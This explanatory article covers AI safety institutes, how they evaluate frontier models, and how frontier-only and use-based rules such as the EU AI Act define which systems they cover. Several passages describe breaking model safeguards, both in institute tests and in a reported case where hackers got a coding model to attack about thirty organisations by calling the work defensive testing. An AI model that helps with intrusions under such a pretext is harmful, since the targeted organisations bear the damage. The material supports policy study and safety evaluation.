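# AI Safety Institutes and the Governance of Frontier AI

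## What is an AI safety institute?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and advises government on their risks. Its staff test what the most capable models can do, for example in hacking or biology, and how well their safeguards work. They report to ministers and to the companies that built the models, and they publish some of their findings. Most institutes have no power to approve or ban models.

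Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023. By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had such an institute or something close to it, according to the comparative policy brief *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and reports more than 100 technical staff.

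### Frontier AI and how institutes test it

AI safety institutes study frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, rather than all AI. The usual definition comes from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union signed. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. It also includes some narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, where these could cause harm on a similar scale.

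The definition is relative, with no fixed size or score. The threshold therefore rises whenever a developer releases something better, and a model can drop out of the category without changing. When GO-Science, the British government's science office, used much the same wording in October 2023, the category consisted mainly of very large neural networks called transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A moving threshold suits a body that only studies models, but it suits a law much less well because a company needs to know in advance whether a duty applies to it.

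A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed, listed four kinds. Researchers use automated question sets, which are broad but shallow, to decide what to examine more closely. In red-teaming, specialists spend time probing the model's abilities and trying to break its safeguards. Uplift studies measure how much further a malicious user would get with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. Agent evaluations test how far the model gets towards a goal when it has tools and little human help.

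In one early example, the institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models released between 2021 and 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over the series. Answering questions is not laboratory work, so this result alone does not establish whether a novice could make a weapon, but it does show how quickly a government's understanding of the technology can become outdated.

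A model may have a dangerous ability but refuse to use it, because its developer trained it to refuse or put filters around it. Safeguard testing, which is separate from testing for the ability itself, measures how much effort it takes to get past these protections. The AI Safety Institute, working with the company Faculty AI, found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

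Institutes would like to do much of this testing before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. If testers find a problem a month before launch, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. After launch, the developer can do less. It can do very little if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download the trained parameters and nobody can recall the copies. The British institute planned from the start to test models both before and after release, but it could not test them all, so it chose models by how accessible they would be and by their likely capacity for harm, which it estimated from the computing power used in training.

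Early testing is difficult because only the developer has the model. Where no law requires the developer to share it, the institute relies on a voluntary access agreement.

### An institute is not a regulator

Suppose testers at an institute find, before release, that a new model can carry out most of a cyber attack unaided. They can tell the developer and warn ministers, but the developer may then fix the model, delay it or release it as it is. A regulator here means a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. It could require the developer to hand over its own test results, and it could act if the developer ignored a warning.

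*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, states that it "is not a regulator" and will not be responsible for release decisions. Under the paper's definition, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for deployment. A few months later, the institute described its work as "a secondary check". Developers carry out the first check, and the Bletchley Declaration gives them a particularly strong responsibility for the safety of their systems.

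An institute also does not certify AI systems. The founding paper disclaims any aim of designating a system "safe", partly because evaluators can underestimate what a system is able to do. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have shown that it has that ability, but a failed attempt does not show that the ability is absent, because they may not have found the way to bring it out.

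An institute without legal powers can still have influence. Araujo and colleagues suggest that government status has probably helped institutes negotiate access, since companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily may face stronger enforcement later. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. The same brief notes press reports that some companies had failed to cooperate with the British institute, which denied the reports.

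Institutes and regulators also need each other. The UK government expected the institute's findings to inform its regulatory framework and planned to share them with regulators. Regulators rarely have staff who can examine a frontier model.

### How the first institutes came about

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a rather different purpose. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained on huge volumes of data and acquire broad abilities. Ministers announced the taskforce on 24 April 2023 in a UK government press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. They based it on the Covid vaccine taskforce and wanted national capability, pilots in public services and wide adoption across the economy. Safety was part of the plan from the beginning, but largely as a way to give businesses and the public enough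 trust to use the technology.

By September the emphasis had moved to risk, and the government had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers explained in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government". In June the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the Taskforce reported more than 50 years of collective experience in the field. By then, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to give its researchers deep access to their models.

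The Taskforce argued for public testing on the grounds that companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The November founding paper added that only governments can run some tests, because those tests bear on national security and draw on very sensitive knowledge. A private auditor could address the first concern more easily than the second.

At the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, countries including China and the United States agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. It recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The declaration commits its signatories to an agenda that includes public-sector capability and tools for safety testing, but it creates no institute and imposes no legal duty.

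A smaller group went further on the second day and backed collaboration on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as supporters. It does not list China.

Britain used the occasion to turn the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Only the safety research and evaluations moved to the institute. The work on new public-sector uses of AI and on strengthening British capability stayed with the department, so by November the new body had largely lost the purpose set for the Taskforce in April 2023.

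The American announcement came on 1 November, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute was to be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), said the institute would facilitate standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks. Because one institute had grown out of a research team and the other out of a standards agency, their early output differed.

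### The first wave

Japan set up the third institute in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese bodies the "first wave" and find three characteristics they share.

AI safety institutes are technical bodies inside government. Being part of government gives them money, authority and, at times, information that other agencies would not show to an outsider. Their technical focus has helped them recruit. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, known for research on whether debate between AI systems can help people supervise them.

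AI safety institutes have a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, not for AI policy as a whole. The reasoning is that existing agencies are better placed to deal with AI in their own sectors, but frontier AI changes too fast for a department that looks at it only occasionally to keep up.

The institutes have no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues think this is an advantage because it has kept them small, quick and out of some political fights, but they also note the concern that a body that works so closely with industry may lose its impartiality.

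The work falls under three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluation runs through all of them.

- **Research** means finding out what models can do and how to make them safer. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.
- **Standards** work turns such findings into guidance on how developers should behave. In July 2024 the American institute published draft guidelines on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. They covered how to set risk thresholds and how to guard against theft of a model.
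- **Cooperation** means passing knowledge between governments, companies and researchers. Before Anthropic released its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in June 2024, the British institute evaluated it and shared the results with its American counterpart.

The account describes the three institutes as of October 2024, when they differed more than their common label suggests. Only Britain had published substantial evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, around a dozen staff and $10 million. The Japanese institute had said it would not conduct its own research and development, and planned to draw on evaluations done abroad. The claim that evaluation lies at the core of the first wave therefore described Britain's work, but only the plans of the other two.

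### Bodies that fit the definition poorly

The hardest body to classify is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Much of its daily work resembles that of an institute. It has an AI safety unit, treats model evaluation as a core activity, holds technical talks with institutes abroad and represents the EU in their international network. But it is also a regulator that can demand information and seek fines. Developers are free to ignore the American institute's guidance, whereas the AI Office steers the writing of a code of practice, and a company that stays outside the code must prove in other, more burdensome ways that it complies with the law.

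The EU's AI Office is best treated as a regulator that also does an institute's work. It has legal powers, which AI safety institutes otherwise lack, but it also represents the EU among them, and the EU has no other institute. General statements about what institutes can and cannot do should therefore exclude it.

Other bodies depart from the definition in smaller ways. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre. The French body also carried out evaluations, but France's approach to AI gave innovation more weight than safety. Canada had announced an institute but had not yet given many details. China's AI Safety Network brings together several organisations that work on safety, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement, so it hardly counts as a state-backed body. Several of these arrangements have changed since 2024.

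### Terms and names

People use "general-purpose AI" in two very different senses. In EU law, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. A model that drafts letters, translates and writes a little code may qualify even if it is far less capable than frontier models. People also use the phrase more loosely for any measure aimed at AI in general.

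The second is better called "rules for all AI", meaning laws and guidance that apply to a system because of what it is used for, however large or capable it is. For example, a rule on software that sorts job applications would cover both a simple scoring program and a frontier model. The EU's duties for general-purpose models instead apply to the model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

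The institutes' names can be confusing. Many writers call any such institute an "AISI", though that is also the short name of the British body, and both the British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their titles. An executive order of September 2026 told US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for the same technologies that the statute calls artificial intelligence, as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The latest American name therefore does not mean that the centre deals only with machines cleverer than people.

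| Jurisdiction | Name | Period | Short name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Foundation Model Taskforce | April to September 2023 | none |
| Britain | Frontier AI Taskforce | September to November 2023 | none |
| Britain | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 | AISI |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | since February 2025 | AISI |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 (announced) to June 2025 | USAISI, or AISI |
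| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 to October 2026 | CAISI |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | since October 2026 | CAISSI |
| European Union | European AI Office | since 2024 | AI Office |

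## Why do some AI rules apply only to frontier systems and others to all AI?

Which AI systems a rule should cover depends on the source of the hazard lawmakers want to prevent. Some hazards come from what a model can do, such as helping a novice break into a computer network. Rules against these hazards should apply to the model itself, and only the most capable models need them. Other hazards come from how somebody uses a system, for example to decide whom to hire or lend to. Rules against these should apply to the use, almost regardless of the model's size.

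AI safety institutes work on the first kind of hazard. Courts, data protection authorities and the regulators of banks, medicines and workplaces deal mainly with the second. The case for frontier-only rules depends on ordinary regulation missing the first kind, not on the second being unimportant.

### The case for frontier-only rules

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the argument at length a few months before the first institutes opened. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such rules would bind. They define frontier models as foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They say "could" because they want some duties to apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous.

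Their first reason is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but there is less dispute that users keep finding new abilities after release, by asking a model to reason step by step or by connecting it to a search engine. A rule that takes effect only when a hospital or a bank buys the finished product may therefore come too late.

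Safeguards are also hard to make reliable, partly because the same ability can be used for good or bad purposes. A model that can write a company's internal announcements can also write a propagandist's disinformation, and the developer cannot distinguish these uses while building the model.

The remaining reason is that models spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, so many more people could misuse one than build one. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the trained parameters on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 adapting it to try to recreate ChatGPT. Copying can take longer. An open version of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about two years. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their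 examples may not be typical.

Rules for particular sectors deal poorly with the risks of general-purpose models. They work on organisations that a regulator can easily find, such as banks and police forces, but a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to plan an attack belongs to no regulated sector. Developers also offer one model to thousands of other businesses, so a dangerous ability in it can reach users whom nobody identified beforehand.

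Cost is the reason for limiting these rules to frontier models, although the argument so far might justify them for every general model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects such rules to concern five to ten of the world's biggest companies, each training a frontier model only once or twice a year. Compliance would cost these companies a small fraction of what they spend on development, and everyone else would face no extra burden. Belfield acknowledges that this case assumes progress will continue to depend on very large amounts of computing power. It would be considerably weaker if developers found a way to reach the same abilities with much less.

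### How the premises have held up

Events since 2025 support some of these premises better than others.

The record on unexpected abilities is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because, after its own tests, it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. So a developer can look for a dangerous ability and still not know whether its model has it. But that uncertainty does not mean the ability would come as a surprise. When GPT-5.5 completed the British institute's simulated cyber attack in spring 2026, the testers had designed the exercise to look for that ability, and another model had already completed it.

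The premise that one model underlies many products has held up well. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask how EU law classifies Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Harvey, an assistant for lawyers, because such tools have so many uses. Misuse has also come from outside any regulated sector. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations after telling the model the work was defensive testing.

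A developer cannot fix every problem in the model itself. It can train a model to refuse requests about nerve agents, but it cannot ensure that an employer's shortlist is fair, because that depends on the employer's criteria and on who applies.

Almost certainly, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. EU lawmakers took account of this difficulty in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It bans certain systems that produce sexual deepfakes, and providers are expected to take corrective action when users get around the safeguards. The recitals limit this to action that is reasonable given how the provider released the system, citing open-source releases as an example.

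The premise that few developers would bear the cost looks weakest. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its January 2025 model, R1, on an earlier model called V3, and it put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure understates the total cost because it leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Even so, a fairly small company had come close to the leaders only months after Belfield said frontier training was beyond the reach of any start-up.

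A cheaper model that only matches last year's best does not count as frontier AI, but if last year's best could help with an attack, the cheaper one can too. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggest that once testers have identified a dangerous level of ability, regulators should also cover training runs likely to reach it, even if the resulting models are no longer the best available. Such a rule would still not apply to most AI, but it would cover more companies every year.

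### The case for rules for all AI

Simple software harmed people well before frontier models existed. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that as a measure of illness. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, the program ranked them as healthier than white patients who were equally sick. The error came from using cost to measure illness, so testing whether the program could help with weapons would not have revealed it, and a larger model with the same target could have repeated it.

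The EU AI Act deals with such cases by listing uses that it calls high-risk. A system on the list is legal, but its provider, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the stand-alone uses fall into eight areas:

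- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and some insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A separate branch of the high-risk rules covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

For the eight areas, the Commission's test is whether the provider intends the system for a listed use, regardless of the model's size or general ability. Adding a person who approves each decision does not alone exempt the provider from the duties, because human oversight is one of them and does not change what the system is for.

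Rules based on use also assign oversight to people who know the setting. A financial supervisor knows what duties a lender has to applicants it rejects. A medical regulator has experience weighing missed diagnoses against false alarms. A cyber attack specialist at an AI safety institute would have to learn both.

The drawback of regulating by use is that the rules can cover many firms. The drafters of the Act tried to limit that number with a closed list of uses and an exemption for listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) still considers the high-risk rules excessive and calls the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real". EU lawmakers conceded in the Omnibus that compliance was more burdensome than expected, but they blamed late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities.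 Their explanation implies that the duties are sound and companies only need more time, a view Raposo rejects.

### One CV-screening tool, built twice

Suppose a software firm sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants and shows recruiters the best five. It offers two versions. The first sends each CV and the job description to a frontier model and asks for a score. The second uses logistic regression, a statistical model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. It takes a dozen facts from the CV, such as years of experience and gaps in employment, multiplies each by a weight learned from the employer's past decisions, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the employer would have hired this person.

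Both versions can discriminate. If managers used to pass over women who had taken time off to raise children, the small model will learn to penalise gaps in employment. The frontier model was not trained on those decisions, but it may have picked up similar associations from its training text. The small model is easier to inspect because its weights fit on one page. Auditors can test both by changing the name or sex on otherwise identical CVs and comparing the ranks.

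The employer has the same duties under discrimination law for both versions. It also has the same data protection duties, because both versions process personal data to make decisions about people. The Omnibus also makes it easier to test for bias. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that previously only providers of high-risk systems could rely on the Act to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Now providers and users of any AI system can do so if it is strictly necessary, though the law does not require everyone to test for bias.

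Under the AI Act, the tool's risk category depends on what it does with the CVs. The European Commission's *Employment* page classes a tool that scores candidates and lists the top five as high-risk, even if recruiters can override it. A tool that only organises CVs in a searchable database is exempt. The software firm could therefore leave the high-risk category by removing the ranking, but not by replacing the frontier model with a smaller one.

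The small model may, however, fall outside the Act. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) point out that the Act covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), from the law blog Data Protection Report, quotes a passage that places some uses of linear and logistic regression outside that definition. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression falls within the Act when it supports decisions about people, such as who is eligible for public benefits. The council's reading fits the purpose of the high-risk list better, since a rejected applicant suffers the same loss whichever method produced the score. Even if the narrower reading prevailed, discrimination and data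 protection law would still apply.

The two versions differ in whether they could help someone build weapons or carry out cyber attacks. Someone with access to the frontier model might get it to write malicious code, which the version with a dozen weights could not do. If the frontier model falls into the Act's top category, its developer, not the firm that sells the CV tool, must evaluate it, try to break its safeguards and reduce the large-scale risks it poses. Even if the model passes those tests, an employer still wouldn't know whether the tool ranks women lower.

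| Question | Version on a frontier model | Small statistical version | Who would act in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool discriminate unlawfully? | Applies | Applies | Courts and equality bodies |
| Does it use personal data lawfully? | Applies | Applies | Data protection authorities |
| Does it meet the high-risk duties? | Applies from December 2027 | Applies from December 2027, if it counts as an AI system | National market surveillance authority |
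| Could the model help with weapons or cyber attacks? | Applies to the model's developer | Does not apply | AI Office |

The third row has an exception if the frontier model's developer, or another company in the same group, also sells the CV tool. The AI Office would then supervise the tool as well, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A safety institute elsewhere could test the frontier model under a voluntary access agreement, but it would have no reason to examine the CV tool.

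An employer might also skip the software firm and paste the CVs into a general chatbot. In that case the employer has chosen the high-risk use, and DLA Piper warns that the employer may take on a provider's duties.

### Both approaches in the EU AI Act

The AI Act combines the two approaches in five sets of rules. The first three in the table depend mainly on what a system does or what people use it for, and the last two on the model. The dates follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which accounts for the Omnibus. Further detail comes from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum.

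| Rules | What they cover | Main effect | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition at work and in education (with exceptions) | Ban | 2 February 2025 |
| | Systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | Ban | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | The eight listed areas, including hiring, credit and policing | Requirements on accuracy, risk, documentation and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
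| | AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Systems that interact with people or generate content | Tell users, mark synthetic content, disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026; for marking by systems already on the market by then, 2 December 2026 |
| All general-purpose models | Models that can perform many different tasks | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 |
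| Systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | The same dates as for all general-purpose models |

One product can fall under several rows. A chatbot that runs on a frontier model must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and the duties in the last two rows apply to the underlying model. If a company sells the chatbot to employers to rank job applicants, the high-risk duties apply as well.

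The duties on all general-purpose models apply well below the frontier. They serve the more modest purpose of informing companies that need to know what they are building products on and copyright holders who want to know what went into a model. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

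The Act comes closest to the argument of Anderljung and colleagues in its treatment of systemic risk. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale to the products built on them. A biased hiring tool can do serious damage without meeting that definition.

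The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the balance between the two approaches, at least for now. It delayed the high-risk rules for the eight areas from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. Developers of new frontier models will have had legal duties for 28 months before the makers of hiring and credit software face theirs. Lawmakers chose fixed dates rather than making the dates depend on the standards being ready.

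Some older systems may be exempt for longer. According to The Legal 500, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply, though public-sector systems are treated separately. An employer could keep using the small statistical tool from the example for years without triggering the duties. The version built on a frontier model will probably change more often, because developers retire old models, but replacing the model may not always count as a significant design change.

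The new ban on sexual deepfakes does not fit neatly into either approach. It covers systems that providers intend for generating such images, and systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate them and lack adequate safeguards. In the second case, providers are liable for what their system can do, even if the model is small. A law can therefore regulate capability without applying only to frontier systems.

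### Objections and replies

Critics worry that frontier work draws attention away from harm that people already suffer. Iyer (2024) reports this concern about the safety institutes' narrow focus in *From Safety to Innovation*. Anderljung and colleagues reply that frontier rules should be one part of a wider programme and that the risks of current systems need urgent action. This is a fair answer about legislation, since the AI Act contains both kinds of rule. The order in which the Act's duties take effect gives the critics some support, although the EU's stated reason for the delay was late standards, not a preference for frontier risks. The objection has more force for budgets, because agreeing that both kinds of risk matter does not settle how to divide the money between them. A ministry that pays for a hundred specialists in frontier models could have given that money to an equality body.

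Another problem is that a model far from the frontier can still be dangerous. The clearest cases are narrow biological and chemical models, which do one scientific task and may need far less computing power than a chatbot. Anderljung and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules. It generated more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that might be as deadly or worse. These were only predictions, and someone would still have had to make the substances.

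Anderljung and colleagues deliberately leave such models out of their definition. They argue that anyone who builds a model to maximise toxicity intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so more targeted laws can deal with them. This argument fits a weapon-maker but not the experiment they cite. Its researchers had built their system to find medicines and avoid toxic compounds, and they simply reversed that preference for the experiment. The Bletchley Declaration, by contrast, includes some narrow AI.

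The AI Act has a gap for models that only design proteins or genomes. They hardly count as general-purpose, and biological research is not among the Act's eight high-risk areas. For now, much depends on developers' choices. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a genome model it published in February 2025. But the model's weights are public, so others can add such data through further training. Rules aimed at the specific danger look more promising than a wider definition of the frontier. They could, for example, cover models trained on data about dangerous pathogens, or require companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders.

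Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and they doubt that controls on models can do much against misuse. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, it has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and banks have more context, so Narayanan and Kapoor want society to strengthen those defences, an approach they call resilience. They also think that limits on the spread of models would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile by concentrating power in a few companies.

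Anderljung and colleagues accept the premise about context, as their example of the propagandist shows, but draw the opposite conclusion. Which side is right depends on the type of harm. Resilience works well against fraud, because banks can refund victims and improve their filters afterwards. It works less well against a new pathogen, where the first failure may do great harm and vaccines take months. Cyber attacks lie in between, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses if they get access in time. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that reduce uncertainty about AI's risks, including research and better incident reporting, so an institute that only tests and publishes fits their approach fairly well.

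Agents make it harder to separate the model from its use. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Its abilities depend partly on those tools, so tests of the model alone can miss what the whole system can do. Its use is also undecided until someone gives it a task. For example, a general office assistant may book trains and choose which job applicants to interview on the same day.

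The European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked components as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. This explicitly applies to agents. A provider cannot avoid the rules by dividing a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts. But the draft also bases the classification on the provider's intended purpose. If the provider of the office assistant never meant it for recruitment, the assistant itself is not high-risk, and responsibility may pass to the manager's company once it uses the assistant to recruit. The company may not realise that it has taken on a provider's duties. The developer that tested the underlying model for cyber attacks had no reason to test how the model ranks applicants.

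## How does a law decide which systems count as frontier?

The usual definition of "frontier" is relative, and the frontier moves with each new release, so lawmakers need a more definite test. They can consider the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, the size of its developer, or whether an official has designated it. Most frontier laws combine at least two of these.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a sensible standard for judging definitions of frontier systems. It requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how complicated it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on all of these points, which explains much of its appeal. Its weakness is that a model's danger may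 depend on things other than the amount of computation used to train it.

### Measuring training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Developers count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The American state laws use 10^26, which is ten times higher, and South Korea also has a compute threshold.

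For a language model, a short formula gives a fair estimate before training begins:

C = 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers used to process each token), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes during training. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, which gives the factor of six. Jared Kaplan and colleagues popularised this approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

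Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half the American one. The same model can therefore count as a systemic-risk model in the EU but fall outside the frontier laws in California and New York.

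In a dense model such as this one, every parameter is active for every token. Many newer models are sparse. Each token passes through only a few of their many sections, so N is much smaller than the total number of parameters. The table compares the Llama model with a sparse model that has 49 billion active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold (10^25) | State threshold (10^26) |
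|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Dense, more data | 405 billion | about 41 trillion | about 10^26 | Above | Borderline |
| Sparse | 49 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Sparse, more data | 49 billion | about 34 trillion | about 10^25 | Borderline | Below |

With the same training data, the sparse model uses less than half the compute set by the EU threshold. Its developer would need to train it on about 34 trillion tokens to reach that threshold of 10^25 operations, and on ten times as many to reach the American one. Yet the sparse model may have more total parameters than the dense one and may perform as well or better.

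An annex to guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describes a second way to estimate compute, based on the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they run and the speed they achieve in practice. Suppose a company trains a model on 16,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The training run passes 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days and reaches the Llama figure after about 69 days. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a data centre holds can make the same calculation, though less precisely.

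### What training compute leaves out

The formula 6ND, applied to the original training data, estimates the computing power used in the first long stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now often follow this stage with a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Generating these attempts, including failed ones, takes computing power that the estimate leaves out. California's definition adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the total, so a developer whose first estimate is just under the threshold must also count the computing power used for them.

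No threshold in these laws counts the compute used to run a model after training. A model that works on a problem for an hour, or makes a hundred attempts and keeps the best, may succeed where a quick answer would fail, but its training compute is the same in both cases. Better training data can also make a model more capable without increasing its training compute.

Laws must also decide who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. Under the EU guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider if it changes the model significantly. The Commission assumes the change is significant when it takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the Llama model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25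 FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person itself has used or intends to use. This appears to leave out a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, even if the fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards.

### The EU's presumption

EU law starts from capability. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this again defines the frontier relative to other models, Article 51 adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Compute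 alone does not decide the classification, but the developer of a model above the threshold has to make the case for an exemption.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test or of learning that it will. The company with 16,000 chips would know this from its training plan. It may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that such arguments must concern the model's capabilities. A developer whose expensive training run produced a mediocre model would have a reasonable case. A developer that relied on its strong safeguards probably would not, because safeguards do not show that the model lacks the capabilities. If the Commission rejects the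 arguments, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, benchmark results, autonomy and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons.

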